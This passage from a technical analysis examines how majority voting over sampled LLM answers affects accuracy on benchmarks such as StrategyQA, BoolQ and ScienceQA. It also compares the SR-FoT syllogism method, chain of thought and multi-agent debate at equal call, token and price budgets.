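| 10% with *p* = 0.2 | 20.0 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| All | 82.5 | 86.2 | 87.2 | 88.2 | 88.6 | 90 |

Voting over eleven samples adds 6.1 points without any change to the prompt. The middle group contributes 4.4 points and the easy group 3.5, while the hard group subtracts 1.9. No number of votes can raise accuracy above 90%, because the model's most common answer is wrong on the last tenth of the questions.

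The accuracy of one sample doesn't determine how much voting adds. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) constructs five cases that all start at 75% accuracy, then rise, fall, stay level or change direction as votes are added. The effect depends on how *p*, the chance that one sample is right, varies across questions. If *p* is 0.75 on every question, three votes score 84.4% and a very large vote approaches 100%. If the model is always right on three-quarters of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting changes nothing. If it is always right on 60% of them and *p* is 0.375 on the others, three votes score 72.7% and a very large vote approaches 60%.

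Voting removes random mistakes but leaves consistent ones. Liu (2026) proves in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that voting over three samples can change accuracy by at most half the share of questions on which two samples disagree. In one test, a Qwen model judged whether a sentence answered a question, with five samples for each of 8,192 items. At a temperature of 0.2, two samples disagreed on 0.6% of the items, so three votes could raise or lower accuracy by at most about 0.3 points, and the measured gain was 0.01 points.

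### Ties and questions with several options

If a coin toss breaks five-to-five ties on a yes/no question, ten votes are exactly as accurate as nine, assuming each vote is independently correct with probability *p*. The tenth vote can change the answer only when the first nine split five to four and it evens the score. It turns a correct majority into a tie with probability 126*p*⁵(1 − *p*)⁴ × (1 − *p*), and an incorrect majority into a tie with probability 126*p*⁴(1 − *p*)⁵ × *p*. Both expressions equal 126*p*⁵(1 − *p*)⁵. The coin toss then reverses half of the majorities of each kind, so the two effects cancel.

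The score can also depend on how ties are broken. In the example with three kinds of question, ten votes end in a tie on 2.3% of the questions. Breaking ties with a coin toss gives an accuracy of 88.2%, and counting every tie as wrong gives 87.1%. On a benchmark like BoolQ, where 62% of the correct answers are yes, answering yes after every tie would add about 0.3 points compared with a coin toss, if ties were equally common whether the correct answer was yes or no. Wan and colleagues give no tie rule in their main text, but if SC-SR-FoT and SC-CoT used the same one, it is unlikely to explain SC-SR-FoT's lead.

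With more than two options, the right answer can win without a majority. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that it only has to be more likely than each wrong answer. Suppose a question has four options, and the model picks the right one 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. With random tie-breaking, a vote over three samples is right 44.8% of the time, a vote over four 48.6%, and a vote over very many almost always. If the model instead picks one wrong option 45% of the time and the right one still 40%, a vote over very many samples is almost always wrong. The gain from three samples to four shows that an even number can help when there are more than two options, as in many ScienceQA questions.

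Wrong answers differ from one another most on open-ended questions. In one of Liu's tests, Qwen3-14B answered 496 GSM8K problems nine times each. The right answer made up more than half of the nine answers on 92.7% of the problems but won the vote on about 93.3%, because the wrong answers sometimes split the remaining votes.

### The first results on StrategyQA

Wang and colleagues, who introduced self-consistency in 2022, reported much larger gains on StrategyQA than the SR-FoT table does. They compared the accuracy of a vote over 40 samples, averaged over ten runs, with that of a single chain of thought at temperature zero. The table gives accuracies in percent and gains in points.

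| Underlying model | One chain of thought | Vote of 40 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 53.3 | 54.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 56.7 | 61.7 | 5.0 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 65.4 | 67.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 6.4 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 75.3 | 81.6 | 6.3 |

The standard deviation between the ten runs was at most 0.5 points, so luck in sampling can't explain these gains. UL2, which did little better than guessing, gained the least, as one would expect of a model whose *p* is below one half on nearly as many questions as it is above. On BoolQ, PaLM scored 71.3% with a direct answer, 74.2% with one chain of thought and 78.4% with the vote.

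One StrategyQA question is whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. At temperature zero, PaLM answered yes without giving a reason. It identified Albany, New York as larger in two sampled chains, one of which compared the populations. Wang and colleagues note that the population figures were not quite right, but the vote counts only the final answers.

In the SR-FoT comparison, voting adds 0.2 to 1.3 points to chain of thought on StrategyQA. The smaller number of samples probably explains little of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results, since they found that five or ten samples bring most of the benefit. The prompts are a likelier cause. Wang and colleagues supplied only the question, so their models had to recall the facts, and one chain might recall a fact that another missed. The SR-FoT prompts probably contained the facts. The newer models also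 made far fewer mistakes without voting, and voting cannot correct any that come from disputed labels in the answer key.

### A vote at a different temperature

Researchers usually raise the temperature when they sample answers for a vote. Wan and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 0.9 with GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen. The difference between their single-round and voting scores therefore reflects both the higher temperature, which changes the distribution the answers are drawn from, and the use of ten samples instead of one.

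Wang and colleagues' results let us compare voting with both a single sample and the temperature-zero answer in one case, UL2 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The model scored 23.6% at temperature zero. At a higher temperature, a single sample scored 19.7% on average, and a vote of ten scored 25.3%. Voting therefore added 5.6 points over a single sample at that temperature, but switching from the temperature-zero answer to the vote would add only 1.7. These figures are rough because the spread between runs was about 2 points.

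Liu measured both effects on yes/no questions. Three small models answered each question five times at each of three temperatures, without written reasoning. The table shows the results for judging whether a sentence answers a question. "One" is the accuracy of a single sample in percent, and "gain" is the percentage points added by voting over five samples.

| Underlying model | One, at 0.2 | Gain | One, at 1.0 | Gain | One, at 2.0 | Gain |
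|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.7 | 0.1 | 78.1 | 2.0 | 75.5 | 2.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 83.0 | 0.1 | 81.5 | 1.2 | 80.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 0.0 | 84.1 | 0.2 | 83.9 | 0.1 |

At a temperature of 0.2, voting added almost nothing because the samples were nearly identical. At a temperature of 1, voting raised Llama's score by 2.0 points, but much of that gain only made up for the 2.6 points Llama had lost at the higher temperature. Qwen's score hardly changed with temperature, and voting hardly improved it.

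When a model writes out its reasoning, a higher temperature can make voting more accurate overall. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested voting on mathematics problems at ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1. As the temperature rose, single samples became less accurate, but votes with enough samples for accuracy to level off became more accurate, often up to a temperature near 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower. The choice of temperature matters for gains of the size in the SR-FoT table. With ten samples on GSM8K, a small instruction-trained Qwen model averaged 79.0% across the ten temperatures and scored 80.7% at the best one.

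For GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen, the gains from voting in the SR-FoT table correctly measure the benefit of switching from one low-temperature answer to ten more varied ones. They probably understate how much voting improves on a single sample at temperature 0.9. Averaging the accuracy of the ten saved samples would give that single-sample score without any new model calls.

DeepSeek-V2 provides a useful control, because its gains from voting involve no change of temperature.

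### When more votes stop helping

Accuracy can rise with the first few votes and then fall. Chen and colleagues observed this with GPT-3.5-turbo on high-school physics questions from MMLU, and they attribute it to the mix of easy and hard questions. For example, if a model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on 70% of yes/no questions and a 0.45 chance on the rest, its expected accuracy is 76.5% with one sample, 80.8% with three votes, 81.6% with five and 81.0% with eleven. With 101 votes it drops to about 75%, below that of a single sample, and it approaches 70% as the number of votes grows further.

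The turn comes about because gains on easy questions run out sooner than losses on nearly balanced ones. When there are already 2*n* + 1 votes, two more change the outcome only if the existing votes are one apart and both new votes go to the side that is behind. This changes the probability of a right answer by

*C* × (*p*(1 − *p*))ⁿ⁺¹ × (2*p* − 1),

where *C* is the number of ways to choose *n* + 1 of the 2*n* + 1 votes. The last factor is positive above one half and negative below it. The middle factor shrinks with every pair of votes, but it shrinks much faster when *p* is 0.9, where *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09, than when *p* is 0.45, where it is about 0.25.

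A similar split appears in real data. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), an open-weight OpenAI model made repeated yes/no judgments about whether coding agents had met set criteria. It was usually right on 80.2% of the criteria and usually wrong on the other 19.8%. On the criteria it usually got wrong, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five and 0% with nine. The 0% is true by definition, because the researchers sorted the criteria by the same nine judgments, but the formula predicts the earlier decline.

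Voting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared voting over five samples with a single answer at temperature zero, using two models of at most a billion parameters on two mathematics benchmarks. Each model was tested with full and with compressed weights, giving eight combinations. Across these, voting corrected a wrong answer on 4% to 12.5% of the problems and turned a right answer wrong on 3% to 10.5%. The net change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Often the right answer was among the five samples but lost to a wrong one that had only two votes.

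In the only case with a net loss, voting spoiled 14 of 200 answers and corrected 8. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time, so this isn't good evidence that voting lowers average accuracy there. Voting did still spoil those 14 answers, however, and a small net gain can hide many such cases. With one of the models, voting corrected 12% of the problems and spoiled 10.5%, for a net gain of 1.5 points.

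Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, reports results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Voting over 64 samples lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for a small Qwen model and on 65.7% for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This can happen because the share of questions that got worse doesn't measure the size of each loss or gain. A question the model answers correctly one time in five can lose at most 20 points, while one on which the right answer is narrowly ahead can gain 50 or more.

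These models were right only about a third of the time, so the correct option was often not their most likely answer. Accuracies in the SR-FoT comparison are between 79% and 95%, so questions where voting does harm should be much rarer there.

At the other extreme, voting adds little when a model already gives nearly the same answer every time. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that 20 samples raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on HotpotQA by only 0.4 points, and that 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500. Loo considers both gains too small to justify the expense. But the tests were small, and 0.4 points on the 250 questions used for Flash-Lite is a single answer. Loo also used a second model call to choose among the replies instead of counting votes, so an occasional decline with more samples may come from that model's mistakes.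 The gain on MATH-500 was only 1.6 points, but it removed four-fifths of the remaining errors.

### The voting gains in the SR-FoT comparison

The table shows how many points voting adds to each method. The chain-of-thought column compares SC-CoT with CoT, and the SR-FoT column compares SC-SR-FoT with SR-FoT.

| Underlying model | Benchmark | Added to chain of thought | Added to SR-FoT | Difference |
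|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | ScienceQA | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| | StrategyQA | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| | BoolQ | 3.4 | 3.3 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | ScienceQA | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| | StrategyQA | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| | BoolQ | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | ScienceQA | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| | StrategyQA | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| | BoolQ | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

Voting adds an average of 1.0 points to chain of thought and 2.1 to SR-FoT. These gains are about as large as SR-FoT's average lead of 1.5 points over chain of thought when each method samples a single answer. A paper that compared a new method with voting to an old one without it could therefore report more than twice the gain that comes from the prompt alone. Wan and colleagues avoid this by applying voting to both methods.

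The 1.2-point gain from voting for SR-FoT on ScienceQA with DeepSeek-V2 is probably an underestimate, because it relies on a reported SR-FoT average that doesn't match the method's subject and grade figures. With averages calculated from those figures, the gain is about 2.1 points.

C-CoT, which counts only the longest chains, never beats SC-CoT in this table, and with GPT-3.5-turbo on StrategyQA it scores 1.1 points below a single chain of thought. Discarding chains leaves fewer votes, which can lower the score even if longer chains are no worse. In the example with three kinds of question, going from nine votes to five lowers it by a point.

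Voting helps SR-FoT more than it helps chain of thought in eight of the nine combinations, but most of the individual differences could be due to chance. If a method's single answer and its vote differ in correctness on 5% of the questions, the difference between two voting gains has a standard error of 0.55 to 0.67 points, and only the 2.3-point difference for Qwen on BoolQ exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The average difference of 1.1 points is more reliable, with a standard error of about 0.2 points if the nine results are independent and about 0.4 if the three models' results on each benchmark are perfectly correlated. SR-FoT therefore probably benefits more from voting than chain of thought does on these benchmarks.

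The higher temperature can't be the whole reason, because the pattern also holds for DeepSeek-V2, whose temperature stayed the same. One hypothesis is that SR-FoT's answers vary more between runs because each depends on five randomly sampled replies. A bad major premise in the second call can mislead all the later calls, and a new run may produce a better one. Suppose each of the five calls has a 2% chance of a random error, and any error makes the final answer wrong. One run is then right 90.4% of the time (0.98⁵), and a vote of nine runs is right 99.9% of the time. A method that reaches 90.4% by always failing on the same questions would gain nothing from voting. Real methods make both random and repeated mistakes, but SR-FoT may make more random ones.

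Evidence from other systems with many steps is mixed. In *Aviary* (2024), a paper on training agents for scientific tasks, voting added about 20 points for agents that used tools over several steps and about 10 for a model without tools. But the researchers excluded failed and unsure runs before counting votes, so part of the gain may come from that filter. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that self-consistency works less well for agents. More steps create more opportunities for random error, which voting can reduce, but voting doesn't help when an agent makes the same mistake every time.

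SR-FoT's larger gains may have other explanations. A reply with no readable answer would count as wrong in a single run, but with voting, the other replies can still give the right answer. Bahuguna, for example, drops replies with no readable answer before counting votes. If 1% of SR-FoT's runs ended without a readable answer and chain of thought had no such problem, voting would add nearly a point more to SR-FoT's score than to chain of thought's. SR-FoT's fourth call, which must rely only on the context, might well produce some of these replies.

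The ten saved samples per question would be enough to test the noise hypothesis. After excluding unreadable replies, researchers could count how often each method's answers to the same question disagree, across all pairs of samples. If the hypothesis is right, SR-FoT's answers should disagree more often than the other methods' at the same temperature. Plotting accuracy for one, three, five, seven and nine votes would also show whether the extra gain comes from voting or from the change of temperature.

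Finding the source of the noise would take new runs. Researchers could keep the explanation and the major premise from one run and repeat only the last three calls ten times. If the answers varied much less than in ten complete runs, the early stages would be responsible. Repeating only the final call would show how much variation arises in the conclusion.

The result would affect how to interpret SR-FoT's lead over chain of thought, which averages 1.5 points with single answers and 2.6 with voting. If random slips hold SR-FoT back, the 2.6-point lead better reflects how often its usual answer is right, although finding that answer takes 50 calls per question. If unreadable replies hold it back, fixing the final prompt might bring much of the same benefit in a single run.

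## Comparing methods at equal cost

SR-FoT scores above chain of thought in every comparison in its table, but it makes five calls to the model for each answer, while chain of thought makes one. Extra calls alone can raise accuracy, as when a method takes a majority vote over several answers. Testing whether SR-FoT uses its calls well requires comparing it with a simpler method that uses the same amount of compute per question.

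### Four kinds of budget

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, measure budgets in calls, tokens and money. For *I* input tokens and *O* output tokens, the token budget is *I* + *O* and the price is *aI* + *bO*, where *a* and *b* are the provider's prices per input and output token. When a provider can draw several replies from one prompt, Wang and colleagues count the prompt's tokens once but count each reply as a separate call.

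Waiting time is a fourth kind of budget, and it depends on whether calls can run at the same time. Ten chains of thought can run in parallel, but the five SR-FoT calls must run in sequence because each call after the first requires the previous call's result.

Which method uses fewer resources can depend on which of these measures is used. Wan and colleagues report no token counts, prices or times for SR-FoT, but their rhyming example gives a rough idea of reply lengths. Its chain of thought has 98 words, and its five SR-FoT replies have 142 in total. The table below compares SR-FoT with a vote over ten chains of thought, based on assumed lengths of 100 tokens per chain, 150 for the five SR-FoT replies in total, and 500 for each prompt with its worked examples.

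| Measure | Vote over ten chains | SR-FoT |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10 | 5 |
| Tokens written | 1,000 | 150 |
| All tokens, if the ten chains share one prompt | 1,500 | 2,650 |
| All tokens, if each chain needs its own copy of the prompt | 6,000 | 2,650 |
| Tokens written one after another (waiting time) | 100 | 150 |

SR-FoT uses fewer resources by three of these measures, and the vote by two. Which method is cheaper depends on how the prices of output and input tokens compare. In August 2023, OpenAI charged twice as much for GPT-4's output tokens as for its input tokens, according to Wang and colleagues. At that ratio, and with a shared prompt, the vote costs as much as 2,500 input tokens and SR-FoT as much as 2,800. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the vote costs as much as 5,500 input tokens and SR-FoT as much as 3,250.

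### Calls per question in the SR-FoT comparison

In the single-round block of the SR-FoT table, Base and CoT use one call per question and SR-FoT uses five. In the multi-round block, SC-CoT and C-CoT use ten, and SC-SR-FoT uses 50 if every sample repeats all five stages. SR-FoT therefore uses five times as many calls as the other methods in both blocks, so neither block compares methods at equal cost.

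SR-FoT does better when compared across the blocks. The table shows SR-FoT's score with five calls minus SC-CoT's score with ten, in points.

| Underlying model | ScienceQA | StrategyQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.0 | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | +3.2 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | +1.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 |

SR-FoT makes half as many calls as a ten-vote chain of thought. It wins five of the nine comparisons, ties one and loses three, with an average lead of 0.5 points. If the two methods disagree on 10% of the questions, only the 3.2-point win and, barely, the 1.1-point loss are larger than chance would explain. SR-FoT therefore does about as well on these benchmarks with fewer calls, which is evidence in its favour, although the calls differ in length.

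Two comparisons with equal numbers of model calls are missing: SR-FoT against a vote over five chains of thought, and SC-SR-FoT against a vote over 50. Anyone with the saved replies could make the five-chain comparison without calling the model again. Ten chains contain 252 sets of five, and averaging the accuracy of votes over all of them would give a precise estimate. A five-chain vote is seldom more accurate than a ten-chain vote when a model is usually right, so SR-FoT would probably compare well.

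The 50-vote comparison would take 40 new chains per question. With DeepSeek-V2, going from one chain to ten added at most 1.4 points on any benchmark. To match SC-SR-FoT, the next 40 chains would have to add 4.4 points on ScienceQA, 2.6 on StrategyQA and 2.0 on BoolQ. This is unlikely because each further vote tends to add less. Catching up is more likely with GPT-3.5-turbo on BoolQ, where ten chains added 3.4 points and SC-SR-FoT is only 2.2 points ahead.

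*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) uses a formula that shows why the gains from voting level off. If the correlation between any two votes is *r*, then *n* votes are worth *n*/(1 + *r*(*n* − 1)) independent ones. When *r* is 0.2, ten votes are worth 3.6 independent votes, 50 are worth 4.6, and no number is worth more than 5. Once more votes no longer help the simpler method, a method that uses more compute and still scores higher has a real advantage.

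The SR-FoT paper compares a syllogism prompt with chain of thought at equal calls only once, using a single-call version of SR-FoT in its ablation on ScienceQA with DeepSeek-V2. The reported scores for that version conflict, ranging from 0.9 points below chain of thought to 1.2 points above it. If the two methods disagree on 10% of the questions, chance could explain any difference in that range. The comparison therefore gives no clear sign that a syllogism helps when the model has only one call.

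### Voting against more elaborate methods

*Reasoning in Token Economies* was an early attempt to compare reasoning methods on equal budgets. Wang and colleagues compared self-consistency with six more elaborate methods, including debate, several ways of breaking a problem into parts, and Reflexion, in which the model criticises its own answer and tries again. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on questions from HotpotQA, CommonsenseQA and three mathematics benchmarks. Each method could use up to about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question.

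Self-consistency usually matched or beat the other methods at the same budget. In the debates, six copies of the model answered separately and then discussed their answers for two more rounds. The first six calls were therefore the same as self-consistency. After that, the debates gained less per call than further independent samples did, and they used many more tokens because every copy had to read the others' responses. The answers also became more alike with each round, which may have made shared mistakes harder to correct.

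Reflexion did worst of the three methods that Wang and colleagues examined most closely. Its results depend heavily on whether the model is told when its answer is right. With that feedback, Reflexion easily beat self-consistency, but models are poor at judging this themselves. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge answers to CommonsenseQA questions, it accepted 98.7% of the correct answers but rejected only 6% of the wrong ones.

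There were exceptions. Plan and Solve, which has the model make a plan before it answers, beat self-consistency on HotpotQA when both used voting. Tree of Thoughts, which searches through possible steps and drops the unpromising ones, beat self-consistency by a wide margin on a number puzzle with GPT-4, even at equal cost, but did much worse than it with GPT-3.5. The tests used only 100 questions per dataset, which is enough to establish large differences like these but not gains of one or two points.

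### Debates between models

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) recorded the monetary cost of multi-agent debate (MAD), in which each agent is a copy of a model. They ran several debate methods and competing methods on seven datasets with GPT-3.5, trying various settings for each method. The dataset most like BoolQ is PubMedQA, which has 500 biomedical questions, each with a text.

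On PubMedQA, the best setting with a single call scored 75% and cost $2.08 for the whole dataset. ChatEval, a debate method, also scored 75% but cost $6.18, and self-consistency scored 74% for $7.50. Medprompt, a voting method that also randomises how it presents the questions, scored highest, with 77% for $7.50. Its 2-point lead amounts to ten answers, and each score comes from the best of several settings, so the methods differ much more clearly in price than in accuracy.

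Smit and colleagues also found that debates are unusually sensitive to their settings. In Multi-Persona, one agent is told to disagree with the other, and a judge decides. This method scored lowest on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions. When the researchers told the agents to agree 90% of the time, the method scored highest, ahead of self-consistency and Medprompt.

This shows that a poor result can reflect poor settings, but it is weak evidence that tuned debates are better in general. The researchers chose the 90% setting using 376 questions that seem to be part of the same dataset, so some of the improvement may be luck. The best setting also varied. More disagreement helped on 50 counter-intuitive arithmetic problems. The 90% setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral, an open-weight model. When Smit and colleagues instead chose each method's settings on other datasets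 of the same kind, self-consistency and Medprompt did best on the medical questions.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. Each debate used about six calls, compared with one for chain of thought. No debate method was significantly better than chain of thought in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

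Two of the benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA, are similar to those in the SR-FoT comparison. These are the accuracies with GPT-4o mini, in percent.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 88.3 | 79.5 |
| Chain of thought | 93.5 | 82.9 |
| Self-consistency | 93.9 | 83.8 |
| Society of Minds (debate) | 90.8 | 80.7 |
| Multi-Persona (debate) | 90.3 | 68.1 |
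| Exchange-of-Thought (debate) | 86.4 | 80.1 |
| ChatEval (debate) | 93.2 | 81.1 |
| AgentVerse (debate) | 92.5 | 80.7 |

Most of the debates beat the direct answer but all lost to chain of thought, so a paper that compared them only with the direct answer could have presented most of them as successes. The comparison with chain of thought is somewhat unfair to Society of Minds and ChatEval, because their prompts did not ask the agents to reason step by step. Adding that instruction improved both methods.

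Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, matched the budgets more closely. They compared a three-round debate between three agents, which takes nine replies, with a vote over nine independent replies. They ran both with 23 open-weight models on 100 questions per task. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Task | One reply | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
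| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single reply on the last three tasks, but voting gained at least as much. On CommonsenseQA, voting beat debate by 2.3 points, a difference that would arise by chance about 1% of the time. All the models answered the same 100 questions, though, so the lead could differ on another set.

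The two methods generated almost the same number of tokens. But the debates took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the agents read one another's replies. Counting only calls or generated tokens would have made the budgets look equal. Some debates also exceeded the software's length limit, and the software cut off the text without warning. Fixing this removed an apparent deficit of 1.8 points for debate.

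Nguyen and colleagues studied a tighter budget, in which each agent has a fixed number of tokens for reading and writing combined. Suppose the limit is 2,000 tokens, the question and instructions take 200, and each message from another agent takes 300. An agent that answers alone has 1,800 tokens left for reasoning. In a five-agent debate, each agent has to read four messages, which leaves 600 tokens.

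Nguyen and colleagues compared voting with debate in 980 combinations of model, task, token limit and number of agents. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of them. It was significantly better in 57% and significantly worse in 0.5%. At a limit of 1,200 tokens, voting was 42 points ahead, largely because the debaters had so few tokens left to answer. The lead almost disappeared when the limit was high, so most of it reflects the tokens debaters use for reading. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues, which found that debate did better than voting when each agent had its own token limit.

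### Mixing different models

Debates might work better if the agents were models with different weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues tested this by choosing at random between GPT-4o mini and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters each time an agent wrote. With this mix, Society of Minds averaged 76.7% across the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% when all the agents were GPT-4o mini and 69.9% when all were Llama.

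The researchers also compared the mixed debate with chain of thought, which averaged 72.5% across the two models, 4.2 points below the debate. However, the average of GPT-4o mini's nine chain-of-thought scores is 77.0%. A user with access to both models could therefore have done slightly better on average with one call to GPT-4o mini than with six calls split between the models. The mixed debate scored higher on some benchmarks, including MMLU (83.5% against 80.7%).

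A vote over replies from the same mixture of models is the better control, and Ferreira and colleagues included one. They formed 80 teams of three different models and tested each on four tasks. The debates scored 1.0 points below the votes on average (95% interval 0.5 to 1.6), even though both used nine replies from the same models. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models, but this did not give debate an advantage over voting.

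### One agent with more room to think

Another use of a large budget is to let one model reason for longer before it answers, as many current models can. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs under equal limits on thinking tokens, using four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue. Like StrategyQA, these benchmarks require combining several facts, but their answers are open-ended.

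The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over all models and both benchmarks. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, separate agents work on them in order, and another agent combines the results. This design is the most similar to SR-FoT of those tested.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
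| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The single agent was ahead at every limit except 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. Its lead over debate was small at the highest limits, and debate sometimes scored higher. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, for example, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9% at the 5,000-token limit. Prompting the single agent to analyse the question for longer raised its score to 45.5%.

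Methods with the same token limit may not use the same number of tokens. On MuSiQue at the 1,000-token limit, the sequential design with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about twice as much visible thinking as the single agent but was less accurate. In this case, the difference in token use strengthens the result for the single agent.

Tran and Kiela also argue that, in principle, a single agent with the full context can always do at least as well as agents that pass messages, because the messages are derived from that context and can't contain more information about the answer. But this assumes that the agent uses the context perfectly, and Wan and colleagues withhold information from some SR-FoT calls because they expect the surplus to distract the model. Tran and Kiela found some support for this idea under extreme conditions. The sequential design did better than the single agent when they masked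 70% of the context or replaced it with random tokens, but worse when the context was intact.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate with self-correction, in which each agent revises its own answer without seeing the others'. It reports that self-correction did at least as well as debate on a hard selection of MMLU questions with all three models tested. Revising an answer may therefore account for gains that seem to come from discussion.

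However, no single method is always best. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) gave two models with about 8 billion parameters a limit of 960 output tokens per question. The models could write one answer, vote over three answers, or debate.

| Underlying model | Benchmark | One answer (%) | Vote of three (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
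| Llama 3.1 8B | MuSiQue | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | MuSiQue | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | GSM8K | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate won only with Llama on MuSiQue, where it also produced far more text than the vote. On GSM8K, the token limit may have harmed the debates, since each agent had just 192 tokens for its first answer.

None of these equal-budget experiments tested ScienceQA, StrategyQA or BoolQ, and debate differs from SR-FoT, which uses each call to build on earlier ones, not to dispute them. We therefore can't infer how SR-FoT would compare with a vote over five chains. But gains over a single answer often disappear when the simpler method gets the same budget, so the gains reported on these three datasets might also disappear in an equal-budget comparison.

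### When a higher price is worth paying

A method can be worth using even if another is more efficient. One way to judge whether it is worth using is to calculate how many extra calls it needs per additional correct answer. The table gives this number for the SR-FoT comparison, using the average gains over all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| Change of method | Extra calls per 1,000 questions | Extra correct answers | Calls per extra correct answer |
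|---|---|---|---|
| CoT to SR-FoT | 4,000 | 15 | about 270 |
| CoT to SC-CoT | 9,000 | 10 | about 880 |
| SR-FoT to SC-SR-FoT | 45,000 | 21 | about 2,100 |

By this measure, SR-FoT makes better use of its extra calls than ten-vote chain of thought, though chain of thought would probably use its calls more efficiently with five votes than with ten. Adding a vote to SR-FoT takes many more calls, but 2,100 short calls may still cost less than a mistake in a medical or legal setting. For someone sorting millions of web pages, even 270 calls may be too many.

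The cost of a single method can also rise steeply for a small gain. Wang and colleagues ran Tree of Thoughts on 100 number puzzles, with GPT-4 proposing the steps. It solved 72 puzzles for $33.53 when GPT-3.5 judged the steps, and 76 for $159.87 when GPT-4 judged them. The four additional solutions cost an average of about $32 each.

Another option is to use the more compute-intensive method only on some questions. Hu and colleagues had the models vote three times on each MuSiQue question and start a debate only if all three answers differed, which happened on 25% of the questions with Llama and 31% with Ministral. Accuracy was higher than with the best single method for each model, by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but both gains could be due to chance. The rule can't help when all three votes give the same wrong answer.

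Spending the same money on a better model might also raise accuracy more. On BoolQ, GPT-3.5-turbo reached 85.0% with SC-SR-FoT, which makes 50 calls per question, while DeepSeek-V2 scored 86.3% with a single direct answer.
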